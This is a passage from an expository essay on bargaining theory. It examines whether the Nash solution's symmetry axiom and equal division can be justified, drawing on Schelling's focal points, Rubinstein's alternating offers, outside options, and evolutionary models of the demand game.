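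He supposed that two people have until midnight to agree on how to divide 100 dollars, and that each keeps a current offer on record. Changing an offer takes at least a little time, so there must be a last moment at which anyone can begin to change one, and it must be the same for both players. Offers made at that moment are final, and neither player can see the other's in time to respond. The bargaining therefore ends in something very like the Nash demand game, in which both players name their demands without seeing each other's. Either player can force this ending by refusing to agree earlier. If both know how that game would end, nothing they say beforehand makes any difference.

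Schelling compared this to a foot race among people who all run at exactly the same speed and know it. Every race ends in a tie, so the only interesting question is how the rules treat ties, and it isn't clear why anyone would run.

The game resembles real bargaining again when the players can change each other's options. Schelling added a turnstile that lets a player leave the room but not return, with that player's last offer still standing. If Ada demands 90 dollars and leaves first, Ben can take 10 or nothing. The rules could still treat them equally, for example if a coin toss decides who starts nearer the turnstile. Both have the same prospects before the toss, but one will end up with most of the money.

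An analyst could say that this game supports symmetry because each player can expect 50 dollars on average. Schelling thought that anyone who stopped there would understand very little about how people would play. Players with equal opportunities have equal chances, but they need not end up with equal shares. This matters for Nash's original interpretation too, because two equally skilled bargainers can still get very different shares if only one of them can act first.

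### Can a social contract do without a moral premise?

Contractarian philosophers try to derive principles of justice from what rational people would agree to. Some want to rely on rationality alone, so that even someone with no moral commitments has a reason to accept the result. These philosophers face a serious problem if symmetry is an assumption separate from rationality.

A contractarian of this kind needs bargaining to have one answer, because a theory that permits both 50–50 and 99–1 gives no guidance about justice. Self-interest does not supply one, since every division of the 100 dollars is an equilibrium. Symmetry helps to rule out the surplus answers, but Schelling's example suggests that people can depart from it without error. If so, the social contract gets its impartiality from a substantive requirement that the philosopher added to rationality. That requirement may be a good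 one, but Ada, who stands to get 70 dollars under the local custom, can rationally reject it, and the aim was to find principles that she could not rationally reject. Switching bargaining rules doesn't help much, because the main alternatives, including the one that the philosopher David Gauthier used, also assume symmetry.

A contractarian can reply that Schelling's players, who have a deadline, a blackboard and a history, are answering a different question. The contractarian asks what rational people would agree to if we specified only their preferences and options and let them bargain for as long as they liked without penalty. In that setting, one can argue for symmetry without mentioning fairness.

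1. When bargaining is free and has no deadline, nobody has a reason to accept an offer while they believe they could get a better one.
2. The parties therefore agree only when each believes that the agreement is the best that he or she can get.
3. Suppose that the proposal gives Ada 80 dollars and Ben 20. Ben will accept only if he believes that Ada would never take less than 80.
4. Ada and Ben have the same options, preferences and powers of reasoning, and the question specifies nothing else about them. Any reason to think that Ben would settle for 20 is equally a reason to think that Ada would. Ben therefore has no ground for believing that 20 is the most he can get.
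5. The same objection applies to every unequal division, so if the parties agree at all, they agree on equal payoffs.

Schelling's objection applies to the fourth step, since a custom or a blackboard could give Ben the belief that this step rules out. The contractarian answers that customs belong to particular people, and the question concerns rational people in general. This is a reasonable answer, but it limits the conclusion to a hypothetical contract. A critic can also ask why we should consider people without their deadlines and customs in the first place. If the reason is that it would be unfair to let such advantages count, the argument again relies on the moral premise, this time in its choice of question.

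Even if every step holds, the argument doesn't show that bargaining has a unique result. It describes what the parties must believe once they have agreed, but not how they come to believe it. Ada and Ben could each hold out for 60 dollars forever without contradicting any of the five steps. The argument also applies only when the parties' positions are interchangeable. Otherwise, we need further axioms to pick an agreement, and those can also be disputed.

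### Bargaining without the axiom

Without symmetry, Nash's other requirements leave the weighted Nash solutions. If the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ add up to 1, these solutions maximise

*g*₁^*w*₁ × *g*₂^*w*₂.

Suppose that Ada's weight is 2/3 and Ben's is 1/3, and that both have utility proportional to money. If Ada gets *x* of the 100 dollars, we have to maximise *x*^(2/3) × (100 − *x*)^(1/3). Taking logarithms doesn't change where the maximum is, so we can maximise

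(2/3) ln *x* + (1/3) ln(100 − *x*)

instead. Setting the derivative to zero gives 2/(3*x*) = 1/(3(100 − *x*)), so *x* = 2(100 − *x*), and *x* is 200/3. Ada gets about 67 dollars and Ben about 33. The weighted product is about 52.9 there, compared with 50 at an equal division and 50.4 at 80–20. When the parties are dividing money and value it in this way, each one's share of the surplus is simply equal to his or her weight.

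Nakada and Nakamura explain why the weights appear. They use a version of independence of irrelevant alternatives for rules that may select several agreements at once. Together with efficiency and continuity, it implies that the rule selects the highest-ranked available payoff pairs, using a single ranking of all possible pairs. Scale invariance means that multiplying one party's payoffs by a constant can't change the ranking. In logarithms, multiplying becomes adding, so adding the same amounts to both options being compared can't change how they rank. A theorem of Bruno de Finetti then implies that the ranking must follow a weighted sum of the logarithms, which is equivalent to ranking by the weighted product. If Ada's weight is 2/3, a 1 per cent increase in her gain counts as much as a 2 per cent increase in Ben's. The derivation doesn't require the two weights to be equal unless we add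 the symmetry axiom.

The weights can represent bargaining skill, patience or an arbitrator's view of what each party deserves. We may not be able to infer the weights by watching people bargain. Nash's own solution also gave a 67–33 split when Ben alone had square-root utility, so an observer who sees only how the money is divided can't tell whether Ben is a weaker bargainer or a more cautious one.

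The weights can also be read as probabilities in a coin toss. Under Nash's solution, each party does at least as well as it would if a fair coin decided who got their best possible outcome and who got nothing. Under a weighted solution the same holds for a biased coin, so with the weights above Ada gets at least two-thirds of her highest possible gain and Ben at least one-third of his. Anbarci and Sun (2012), in *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions*, showed that a requirement of this kind, together with independence of irrelevant alternatives, is enough to characterise the whole class of weighted solutions. Choosing equal weights then means requiring any agreement to be at least as good for each party as a fair coin toss.

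Nakada and Nakamura also relax the requirement that a rule compare every pair of agreements. Suppose one available agreement is equal but gives everyone little, and another is unequal but has a much higher total. An arbitrator may be unable to rank them and so accept both. If a third agreement becomes available that is better for everyone than the equal one, it seems sensible to drop the equal one but keep the unequal one. The usual set-valued version of independence of irrelevant alternatives forbids this, because it requires that agreements chosen together be either all kept or all dropped when another becomes available. Nakada and Nakamura replace it with two weaker axioms, and prove that the rules satisfying these, along with efficiency, scale invariance and continuity, are exactly what they call the coarse Nash solutions.

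Some of these rules use a range of weights and reject an agreement only if another is better under every weight in the range. For example, if an arbitrator thinks Ada's weight lies between 1/3 and 2/3, the rule accepts every efficient division of the 100 dollars from 33–67 to 67–33 and rejects 80–20. The least decisive rule accepts every efficient division. Each coarse Nash solution includes the choices of at least one weighted Nash solution.

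Adding anonymity makes the accepted range the same from both sides, and the rule then always accepts whatever Nash's solution would choose. Nash's solution is itself one of these anonymous rules. When two people with utility proportional to money divide 100 dollars, it accepts only 50–50, so equal division is the only split that all these rules accept, although many accept others too.

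## Would two self-interested bargainers reason their way to the symmetric split?

Nash's axioms don't rule out Ada holding out for the 70 dollars that local custom gives her. A stronger argument would assume two people who want only money, specify the moves they can make, and show that they still end up at 50–50.

Nash modelled the negotiation himself, and he held that the model and a list of axioms are complementary, because each "helps to justify and clarify the other". Economists now call the search for such models the Nash programme. In their 1989 survey, Binmore and colleagues explain that the theorist writes the ploys available to negotiators in some setting as moves in a formal game, then checks whether the proposed solution is an equilibrium of that game. They also say the theory has only "peripheral relevance" to the question of what a just agreement is.

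The demand game has many equilibria, including both 50–50 and 99–1, so each model has to add something to distinguish between them. Ada and Ben again have 100 dollars to divide and get nothing if they fail to agree. Unless stated otherwise, each person's utility is proportional to the money they receive.

### Zeuthen's rule for who concedes

Frederik Zeuthen's 1930 account of bargaining starts after both sides have made incompatible demands. Suppose Ada demands 80 dollars and offers Ben 20, while Ben demands 70 and offers Ada 30. Each can accept the other's offer or hold out and risk the other ending the talks.

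If Ada accepts Ben's offer, she gets 30 dollars. If she holds out, she gets 80 if Ben gives in and nothing if he walks away. A 37.5 per cent chance of 80 dollars is worth 30 to her, so she will hold out as long as the chance that he walks away is below 62.5 per cent. Ben is choosing between 20 dollars for certain and a chance of 70, so he can tolerate a risk of up to about 71 per cent. Under Zeuthen's rule, the party who can tolerate less risk makes the next concession, so Ada concedes.

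*Outside options and confidence in Zeuthen-Hicks bargaining* (Dias and Vetschera, 2019) sets out the algebra that connects this rule to Nash's solution. Ada's limit, 1 − 30/80, is lower than Ben's, 1 − 20/70, because 30/80 is greater than 20/70, or equivalently, 30 × 70 is greater than 20 × 80. The two payoffs multiply to 2,100 under Ben's proposal and 1,600 under Ada's. The party whose proposal has the smaller product therefore has to concede.

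To make Ben concede next, Ada must propose a split with a product above 2,100, so she has to demand less than 70. If she demands 69, the product is 2,139. Each concession raises the product, and the process can continue until the product reaches its maximum of 2,500 at 50–50. Harsanyi (1956) drew attention to this link with Nash's theory in *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games*.

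Zeuthen's rule gives an even split here only because Ada and Ben feel the same way about risk. Suppose Ben has square-root utility and both open by demanding 80 dollars. Ada would tolerate a 75 per cent risk of breakdown, but Ben would tolerate only 50 per cent, so he concedes first. The process then leads to the division that Nash's solution gives, about 67 dollars for Ada and 33 for Ben.

It's also unclear why selfish people would follow the rule. Ada's limit of 62.5 per cent is the largest risk she would accept, but it doesn't measure the risk she faces. Dias and Vetschera point out that each party worries the other will quit, yet neither ever considers quitting. They also note that each expects the other either to accept or to leave, although the model has them exchanging offers for many rounds.

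Binmore and colleagues describe Harsanyi's short version of the model, which makes the gap easier to see. If the opening demands are incompatible, the parties decide simultaneously whether to concede or hold out. If both concede, each gets what the other offered, and if both hold out, they get nothing. This stage has three Nash equilibria. In one, Ada concedes and Ben holds out. In another, Ben concedes and Ada holds out, which gives her the full 80 dollars even though she should concede under Zeuthen's rule. In the third, both choose at random. Harsanyi needed extra principles of rationality, which Binmore and colleagues call "semi-cooperative", to select the equilibrium that fits Zeuthen's rule.

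Dias and Vetschera revised the model to remove the oddities. In their version, a party quits only if a better opportunity appears elsewhere, and each party expects the talks to end somewhere between the two current offers. A confident negotiator expects to finish near their own offer. If the parties are equally confident, the process still leads to Nash's solution. Otherwise it leads to a weighted Nash solution that depends only on the ratio of their confidence levels. If Ada is twice as confident as Ben, she gets about 67 dollars, whether or not her confidence is justified.

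### Nash's smoothing of the demand game

In the demand game, a 70–30 split is stable because asking for one extra dollar destroys the agreement. In 1953 Nash made the penalty less abrupt. Suppose Ada and Ben are slightly unsure how much money there is, so demands totalling a little over 100 dollars may still succeed. Let *h* be the probability that a pair of demands succeeds. It equals 1 when the demands total 100 dollars or less and falls smoothly towards 0 as the total rises. Each player's expected payoff is their demand multiplied by *h*.

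If Ada demands about 70 dollars and Ben about 30, one more dollar would increase Ada's share by about 1.4 per cent and Ben's by about 3.3 per cent, provided the demands succeed. The extra dollar lowers *h* by the same amount whoever asks for it, since only the total matters. If the added risk is just enough to stop Ada from asking for more, it is not enough to stop Ben. Both want to keep their demands only when the demands are equal.

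One of the functions that Duman and Trockel use lets us calculate the demands exactly. If *T* is the total demanded as a fraction of 100 dollars, *h* is exp(−(*T* − 1)²/ε) for *T* above 1. It falls like the side of a bell curve, more gradually when ε is larger. With ε at 0.1, each player demands about 54.60 dollars, and the demands succeed about 92 per cent of the time. With ε at 0.01, each demands about 50.50 dollars, and the demands succeed about 99 per cent of the time. As ε shrinks to zero, the demands approach 50 dollars each.

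The same method works when the set of possible agreements has another shape. If the demands are *x* and *y*, the pair that maximizes *x* × *y* × *h* is an equilibrium of the smoothed game. As the smoothing disappears, *h* stops mattering for demands that fit, and this pair approaches the agreement with the largest product of gains. Binmore and colleagues sketch a proof that every equilibrium with some chance of agreement converges to that agreement. The proof requires both players to face the same probability of success, but *h* can respond differently to Ada's demand than to Ben's.

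Luce and Raiffa accepted the mathematics in their 1957 textbook, *Games and Decisions*, but wrote about Nash's way of singling out one equilibrium that "we fail to see why it is relevant". One reason for doubt is that Ada and Ben know there are exactly 100 dollars in the original game, and that game has a continuum of equilibria no matter how many would disappear if the players were unsure of the amount. Later authors were more sympathetic. Osborne and Rubinstein (1990), in *Bargaining and markets*, related Nash's approach to a refinement by the economist Reinhard Selten that keeps only equilibria that survive small mistakes by the players.

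Duman and Trockel raised a different objection in 2020. They noticed that all confirmations of Nash's result had used disturbances built around the ordinary product of the gains, and that nobody had checked whether other equilibria pass a similar test. They let the smoothing affect the two players differently. To give Ada a weight of 2/3, for example, they multiply her demand by *h*<sup>3/4</sup> and Ben's by *h*<sup>3/2</sup>. When *h* is 90 per cent, these factors are about 0.92 and 0.85. Ben now loses more from any excess, so he asks for less, and the players approach 67–33 as the smoothing vanishes.

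A suitable choice of powers can make any weighted Nash solution the stable one. Duman and Trockel proved that every efficient division in which both players get something is the stable one for exactly one weight. They concluded that the symmetric solution is no more stable than the others.

Nash's version does have the advantage of using a single probability, which is the natural way to describe a pair of demands that either succeeds for both players or fails for both. Duman and Trockel's two multipliers can't both be that probability, but they could be the players' beliefs, with Ben more worried than Ada that an excessive total will fail. Nash's argument gives a reason to expect 50–50 if the players agree about the danger of asking for too much, but the rules of the original game don't specify whether they do.

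The result also depends on the form of the penalty. In *Equilibrium and Infeasibility*, Reulke, Touati and El-Azouzi (2026) studied games in which players who break a constraint incur a penalty. They call what the equilibria approach as the penalty grows without limit a penalised solution. When each player's payoff is the logarithm of their demand, subtracting a penalty is the same as multiplying the demand by a factor like *h*, so Nash's smoothing is a case of their method. They proved that, with these payoffs, Nash's solution is a penalised solution for every penalty function that is the same for both players.

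Other divisions can be penalised solutions. Reulke and colleagues considered players whose payoffs are their demands, with a penalty based on the distance between the pair of demands and the nearest pair that fits. Once the penalty for an extra dollar is more than a dollar, neither player will push the demands past the total, so 70–30 and 99–1 remain equilibria, along with every other exact division. In Nash's version, a player who asks for too much risks losing their whole share, so the player with the larger share has more to lose. With the distance penalty, the penalty for an extra dollar is the same for both players, so it doesn't push them towards an even split.

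### Rubinstein's alternating offers

In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein published a model without uncertainty, based on a procedure that the economist Ingolf Ståhl had studied earlier. Ada proposes a division and Ben accepts or refuses. If he refuses, he makes the next proposal one period later, and they keep alternating, with no deadline, until one of them accepts. Earlier offers don't bind either of them. The only disadvantage of refusing is the delay.

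Each player has a discount factor between 0 and 1, which is the value today of a dollar received one period from now. Ada's is δ₁ and Ben's is δ₂. If δ₁ is 0.9, Ada values 10 dollars next period the same as 9 dollars now. Rubinstein looked for subgame perfect equilibria, which exclude threats that a player would not carry out.

Suppose Ada keeps a fraction *x* of the money whenever she makes the offer, and Ben keeps a fraction *y* whenever he does. Each should offer the other just enough that the other gains nothing by refusing.

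1. If Ben refuses Ada's offer, he can get *y* next period, which is worth δ₂*y* now. Ada therefore offers him δ₂*y*, so *x* = 1 − δ₂*y*.
2. If Ada refuses Ben's offer, she can get *x* next period, which is worth δ₁*x* now. Ben therefore offers her δ₁*x*, so *y* = 1 − δ₁*x*.
3. Putting the second equation into the first gives *x* = 1 − δ₂ + δ₁δ₂*x*, and so *x* = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

With both discount factors at 0.9, Ada's share is 0.1/0.19, or about 0.526. She offers Ben 47.40 dollars and keeps 52.60. Ben could refuse and get 52.60 in the next period, but that is worth about 47.40 to him today, so he accepts immediately.

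Rubinstein proved that there is no other subgame perfect equilibrium. Binmore and colleagues give a short proof by Avner Shaked and John Sutton. Let *m* be the smallest share that Ada could get in any equilibrium when she proposes first, and let *M* be the largest share that Ben could get when he proposes first. Ben never refuses an offer worth more than δ₂*M*, so *m* is at least 1 − δ₂*M*. Ada can always refuse Ben's offer and get at least *m* a period later, so *M* is at most 1 − δ₁*m*. Together these imply that *m* is at least (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂). We already have an equilibrium that gives her exactly this much, so *m* can't be higher. A matching argument shows that her largest share is the same.

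This result means that custom can no longer determine the split, as it could in the demand game. Suppose both discount factors are 0.9, Ada is older, and everyone in town expects the older party to get 70 dollars. Ada offers Ben 30. He can refuse and then offer her 64, which she would accept because waiting another period for her customary 70 is worth only 63 to her. Ben ends up with 36 dollars one period late, which is worth 32.40 to him now, so he does better by refusing. Schelling could find no mistake in the expectations of two players who settle on an unequal division like this one, but in this game at least one of them would be mistaken.

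The argument needs money to be divisible into small enough amounts. Suppose Ada and Ben can use only whole dollars, and both discount factors are 0.995. Ada's customary 70 dollars next period is worth 69.65 to her today. Since 69 would be too little, Ben must still offer her 70, and he gains nothing by refusing that split. Binmore and colleagues note that when a dollar can be divided only into cents and both discount factors are above 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium outcome. They thought this was rarely a problem in practice, because people usually distinguish amounts of money more finely than the effects of short delays.

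Ada's advantage from going first shrinks as the delay between offers does. If the discount factor is 0.9 for a delay of a day, shortening the delay to an hour raises the factor to about 0.996 and lowers Ada's share from 52.60 dollars to about 50.10. As the delay approaches zero, her share approaches exactly half. Shorter delays also answer the objection that a player who has just refused an offer has no obvious reason to wait a day before making a counteroffer.

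When the parties are not equally patient, the split stays unequal even when the delays between offers are very short. With δ₁ at 0.99 and δ₂ at 0.98, Ada's share is 0.02/0.0298, or about 67 per cent, if she makes the first offer, and about 66 per cent if Ben does. As the delays approach zero, her share approaches ρ₂/(ρ₁ + ρ₂), where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the rates at which Ada and Ben discount the future. Ben's rate is about twice hers, so she gets about two thirds. This is a weighted Nash solution, with each party's weight inversely proportional to their discount rate.

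Ben's impatient choices between money now and money later would also fit someone with Ada's discount factor of 0.99 whose utility is almost exactly the square root of the money he receives. Nash's unweighted solution for that person and Ada is again about 67–33. Binmore and colleagues explain that a theorist can always describe these preferences so that the weights are equal, but the new description doesn't give Ben any more money.

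Equal patience produces an even split only if the procedure is also balanced. Binmore and colleagues note that if only Ada could make offers, she would have all the bargaining power.

Rubinstein also considered players who pay a fixed sum for each period without an agreement. If that sum is 1 dollar for Ada and 1.01 dollars for Ben, and Ada makes the first offer, she gets the entire 100. If her cost is higher than Ben's, she gets only the amount he pays per period. If their costs are equal, there are many equilibria, some of which involve wasteful delay when the costs are small, so equal costs do not single out 50–50. With a discount factor, the player who expects the larger share loses more by waiting, which pulls the shares together. A fixed fee does not have this effect because it is the same whatever share the player expects.

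### Impatience, breakdown and outside options

People may settle quickly because they dislike waiting or because they fear that the deal will collapse. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, analysed a separate model of alternating offers for each motive. In the second model, the players don't mind delay, but after every refusal there is a small probability that some outside event ends the talks for good. That probability has the same effect as a discount factor. If it is 10 per cent, waiting one period reduces a player's expected gain by 10 per cent, as a discount factor of 0.9 does.

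Each model has a single subgame perfect equilibrium, which approaches a Nash solution as the pressure to settle becomes negligible. The two solutions can differ. If the players fear breakdown, the relevant utilities describe their attitudes to gambles, and the disagreement point is what they would get if the talks collapsed. Their bargaining weights are equal because a breakdown ends the talks for both players at once. If they are merely impatient, the disagreement point is what they would get from arguing forever, and the weights depend on their patience.

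Binmore and colleagues combine the two motives in their survey. If the talks break down at a rate λ, each party's weight is proportional to 1/(λ + ρ), where ρ is that party's discount rate. Suppose Ada discounts at 1 per cent a day and Ben at 2 per cent. With no risk of breakdown, Ada gets about 67 dollars. If the talks also collapse at a rate of 5 per cent a day, leaving both with nothing, she gets about 54, because her greater patience helps her less when the deal may vanish before she can use it.

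The same analysis changes how alternatives to an agreement affect the split. Suppose Ada could leave at any time and collect 30 dollars elsewhere, while Ben would get nothing on his own. Splitting the difference treats her 30 dollars as a disagreement payoff, so the surplus is 70 dollars and she gets 30 + 35 = 65, leaving Ben 35.

Now suppose the two alternate offers, with equal patience and very short delays, and Ada can leave after refusing one of Ben's offers. Without this outside option she would get 50. If she threatens to leave unless she gets 65, Ben can ignore her, because leaving would give her 30 and staying gives her 50, so they still agree on 50–50. An outside option changes the split only if it is worth more than the party would get by continuing to bargain. The other side then has to match it but need not offer more. If Ada could get 60 elsewhere, Ben would give her 60 and keep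 40.

| Ada's outside option | Splitting the difference | Alternating offers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| 30 | 65–35 | 50–50 |
| 60 | 80–20 | 60–40 |
| 80 | 90–10 | 80–20 |

The same reasoning applies to Ned and Homer, who could create 150 dollars together, while Ned could get 50 dollars without Homer. If Ned gets the 50 dollars only by walking out, and he and Homer are equally patient, each ends up with 75. Nash's formula does not give this equal split of the money.

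The effect of Ada's 30 dollars therefore depends on when she would receive it. If she would receive it only after choosing to leave, it has no effect. If she would receive it when an accident ended the talks, and both parties settle because they fear such an accident, it belongs in the disagreement point and she gets 65. When the parties settle out of impatience instead, the disagreement point includes income she receives while the dispute continues. Binmore and colleagues give the example of the payments each side receives during a strike. In *An outside option experiment*, the alternating-offers prediction performed well against the split-the-difference one.

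The rule about outside options is sensitive to small changes in procedure. In the model just described, Ada can't leave until she has heard and refused an offer, so Ben always has a last chance to keep her. Shaked found many equilibria when players can instead leave after the other side has refused their offer. Shaked had in mind fast markets in which people trade by telephone and can attach a final ultimatum to an offer. The other side believes the ultimatum in only some of those equilibria. Binmore and colleagues found it worrying that Harsanyi and Selten reached very different conclusions about outside options with another model.

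### When toughness itself causes breakdown

In the alternating-offers models, players can raise their demands up to an exact limit without penalty, and any demand beyond it fails. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, makes the penalty gradual and drops the sequence of offers. Each player chooses how tough to be. Being tougher brings a larger share of the money but makes it more likely that the talks fail and both get nothing.

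In the basic example, a player's share is their toughness divided by the total toughness, and the probability of failure is the total divided by 12. The only equilibrium is for both to choose a toughness of 3. They then split the money equally if they agree, but the talks fail half the time, so each gets only 25 dollars on average. If the risk of failure rises more steeply with toughness, the players are more careful. Rasmusen shows that the probability of failure can be made as small as we like without changing the equal split.

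The player with the larger share loses more if the talks fail, and so has less reason to be tough. Rasmusen suggests that Rubinstein's model works for essentially the same reason, since a player's loss from delay is proportional to what that player will eventually receive.

The equal split depends on toughness working equally well for both players. Rasmusen also lets one player be better at being tough without wrecking the deal, and the player's share then equals a parameter for bargaining power. Differences in preferences can also make the split unequal. In one of his numerical examples, a much more risk-averse player gets 40 per cent of the money. In another, failure only delays the agreement, and a player who discounts the future at 10 per cent gets 44 per cent against an opponent who discounts it at 5 per cent.

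None of these derivations relies on fairness, but each yields an even split only when the parties are equal in whatever respect drives the bargaining. Ada and Ben are interchangeable by assumption, so the derivations give them a selfish reason to settle near 50–50, which the demand game did not. If Ben were more impatient than Ada, the derivations would not support his belief that he deserves half.

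## Can equal sharing arise as a convention?

Ada and Ben could reach 50–50 without any of this reasoning if they had grown up where people share equally. Conventionalists hold that the even split is one of the demand game's many equilibria, and that people think it fair because they have learned to expect it. In the town where the older party takes 70 per cent, people would think 70–30 fair for the same reason. Conventionalists therefore have to explain why a population should settle on equal shares rather than another division.

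### Why 50–50 stands out

Schelling argued that 50–50 is a focal point, and he tried out the idea with informal questionnaires. In one question, people divided 100 dollars into two piles and won a prize only if an unseen partner divided the money the same way. Of 41 people, 36 made equal piles. Fairness can't explain this, because neither pile belonged to anyone. When he asked people to play the demand game for 100 dollars, 36 of 40 claimed 50.

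The focal point moves when the problem contains other clues. Schelling told two people, with incomes of 100 and 150 dollars, that they owed 25 dollars in tax between them. Each had to write down a contribution without consulting the other, and each would pay the full 25 dollars if the contributions fell short. This is equivalent to the demand game, with a 25-dollar refund to divide. But 12 of the 16 people he asked chose contributions of 10 and 15 dollars, in proportion to income. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most people went back to equal shares. He thought the even split of 100 dollars seemed fair only because people had no information that could make it seem unfair.

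Schelling suspected that focal points also matter when people can talk. A bargainer who retreats from 60 per cent to 50 can plausibly refuse to go further, but one who retreats to 49 has no obvious place to stop. A division's fairness and prominence can reinforce each other, so we can't tell from a negotiated 50–50 agreement which one the parties were responding to.

### Demands of 4, 5 and 6

Focal points work only if people recognise the same clue, but evolutionary models don't need that assumption. Suppose members of a large population meet in random pairs to divide 10 dollars under the rules of the demand game, and each person always demands 4, 5 or 6. People tend to copy whoever is doing well. In a standard version of this process, called the replicator dynamics, the share of people making a given demand in the next round is the current share times that demand's average payoff, divided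 by the average payoff of the whole population.

If everyone demands 5, everyone gets 5. A few newcomers who demand 4 get only 4, and a few who demand 6 get almost nothing, so neither group spreads. No other single demand is stable in this way. If everyone demanded 4, newcomers who demanded 6 would get 6. If everyone demanded 6, nobody would get anything, and newcomers who demanded 4 would get 4.

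A mixed population can be stable too. Suppose that two thirds of the people demand 4 and one third demand 6.

- A person who demands 4 always gets it.
- A person who demands 6 gets it from the two thirds who demand 4, for an average of 4.
- A newcomer who demands 5 also succeeds only with those two thirds, for an average of 3.33.

People who copy success won't start demanding 5 dollars, although everyone would get 5 if they all did. The mixed population, in which some demand 4 dollars and others demand 6, averages only 4 dollars per person because two people who both demand 6 get nothing, and two who both demand 4 leave 2 dollars unclaimed.

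The starting mixture determines which of these states the population reaches. If a third of the people start with each demand, demanding 5 earns 3.33 at first. Those who demand 6 earn only 2, and after two rounds they make up only 15 per cent of the population. Demanding 5 then earns about 4.25, and eventually everyone demands 5. If 60 per cent start by demanding 4, 10 per cent by demanding 5 and 30 per cent by demanding 6, enough people keep demanding 6 to drive out those who demand 5.

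In *Bargaining with Neighbors* (1999), the philosophers Alexander and Skyrms simulated a version in which people divide ten dimes and may demand any whole number of them. Out of 100,000 random starting populations, 62,209 ended with everyone demanding half. Another 27,469 ended with some people demanding 4 dimes and others 6, and the rest ended in more lopsided mixtures, such as 3 and 7. With larger or smaller coins, between 57 and 63 per cent of starting populations reached equal division. These percentages are probabilities only if every starting population is equally likely, which the model gives no reason to assume. Even on that assumption, Alexander and Skyrms thought the explanation fell somewhat short, because it makes equal division only more likely than not.

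### When like meets like

In his 1996 book on the evolution of the social contract, Skyrms suggested that people might meet others of their own type more often than chance would predict. If a fraction *p* of the population makes a given demand, each of them meets someone making the same demand with probability *p* + *e*(1 − *p*), where *e* measures the strength of this tendency. With demands of a third, a half and two thirds, an *e* of 0.2 was enough to lead almost every starting population to equal division.

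D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, asked why we should expect people to meet others who make the same demand. Skyrms had pointed out that relatives tend to stay near each other. That would explain this if people inherit their demands genetically, but he also wanted the model to cover imitation and deliberate choice. If people choose their partners deliberately, someone who demands half should look for others who do, someone who demands two thirds should avoid others who do, and someone who demands a third can deal with anybody.

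We can see the effect in the 4–5–6 game. The table shows which mixture of people demanding 4 and 6 is in balance, and what a newcomer who demands 5 would earn there, with *e* at 0.2 for people who seek their own kind and −0.2 for people who avoid it. (For people who avoid their own kind, the chance of meeting it falls from *p* to 0.8*p*.)

| Who sorts | Share demanding 4 and 6 | Payoff from demanding 5 |
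|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 67% and 33% | 3.33 |
| Everybody meets their own kind more often | 83% and 17% | 4.33 |
| Only people who demand 5 seek their own kind | 67% and 33% | 3.67 |
| People who demand 5 seek their own kind, and people who demand 6 avoid theirs | 58% and 42% | 3.33 |

Demanding 4 always earns 4, so a few people who demand 5 can spread only if they average more than 4. They do when everyone tends to meet people who make the same demand. People who demand 6 then meet each other more often and get nothing, so their numbers fall and demanding 5 becomes safer. If only the people who demand 5 tend to meet each other, the mix of people who demand 4 and 6 survives.

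D'Arms and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with thirds and halves. When they let the greediest players avoid one another, the set of starting populations that ended in the mixed state grew by about 67 per cent. It grew by another 13 per cent or so when they lowered players' payoffs to reflect the effort of finding suitable partners.

They also doubted that the demand game resembles much of ordinary life, since real disputes rarely have a referee who takes the money when the demands are too high. Food that spoils while people argue over it is a closer match, but people in that situation usually know each other, so they can choose whom to deal with.

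Skyrms answered that his claim of explanatory significance was "meant to be modest". He had called the result only the beginning of an explanation of our concept of justice. In *Reply to critics* (1999) he argued that imitation gives a reason to model culture with the replicator dynamics, and that the bargaining game applies widely to social exchange. Genetic inheritance may not favour equal division. In *Sex and the Evolution of Fair-Dealing*, the philosopher Neil Tennant got very different results from Skyrms's when he modelled the genes behind each demand.

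### Mistakes, memory and neighbours

In 1993 the economist Peyton Young published a model in which people learn from precedents instead of copying successful neighbours. Members of two groups, such as landlords and tenants, meet in pairs to play the demand game. Each player looks at a sample of recent demands by the other side and makes the demand that would do best against it. Occasionally a player makes a mistake or a random demand. A long enough run of mistakes can overturn any convention, but some are harder to overturn than others. Young proved that as mistakes become rarer, the population spends almost all its time in the convention that is hardest to overturn, which he called stochastically stable.

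Suppose that landlords get 70 dollars out of 100 and tenants get 30. If some tenants mistakenly ask for 31, a landlord can avoid a clash with them by asking for 69. This earns the landlord more on average once more than 1 in 70 of the tenants in the sample have asked for 31. If some landlords mistakenly ask for 71, a tenant earns more on average by asking for 29 only once more than 1 in 30 of the landlords in the sample have asked for 71. Landlords therefore lower their demands after fewer mistakes, and the convention is more likely to move towards equality than away from it. If both sides look at samples of the same size and value money in the same way, the two thresholds are equal only at 50–50.

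Young's model can favour an unequal split when one side looks at more precedents than the other. If landlords look at 200 precedents and tenants at only 100, it takes twice as many mistakes to make up a given fraction of a landlord's sample as of a tenant's. The numbers of mistakes needed to make each side change its behaviour are then equal when landlords get about two thirds. In general, the most stable convention is a weighted Nash solution, which gives the better-informed side more. But if some tenants become landlords and some landlords become tenants, 50–50 is the stable convention.

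Alexander and Skyrms objected that this kind of explanation "lives at infinity", because the necessary mistakes may take an extremely long time to occur. In the mixture of 4 and 6, demanding 5 yields more than demanding 4 only if more than 80 per cent of people demand 5 or less. In a population of 10,000, about 1,334 of the people who demand 6 would have to try 5 at the same time.

"Bargaining with Neighbors", a 1999 paper by Jason McKenzie Alexander and Brian Skyrms, found that equal division spreads much faster when people deal only with their neighbours. In its simulations, 10,000 players on a square grid each played the ten-dime game with the eight players around them. After each round, every player copied their most successful neighbour if that neighbour had done better than they had. Equal division took over in more than 99.5 per cent of trials, after an average of about 16 rounds.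 It failed only when fewer than 17 players started out demanding half. When each player instead had eight new random partners each round, the success rate fell to between 68 and 70 per cent, so the higher rate was mostly due to the fixed neighbourhoods.

Equal division spreads at the boundary between groups. Someone who demands 6 at the edge of a block of people demanding 5 has at most five neighbours who demand 4, so they earn at most 30. In that case, a person demanding 5 just across the boundary earns 35, from five neighbours who demand 5 and two who demand 4. The person demanding 6 sees this and switches to 5.

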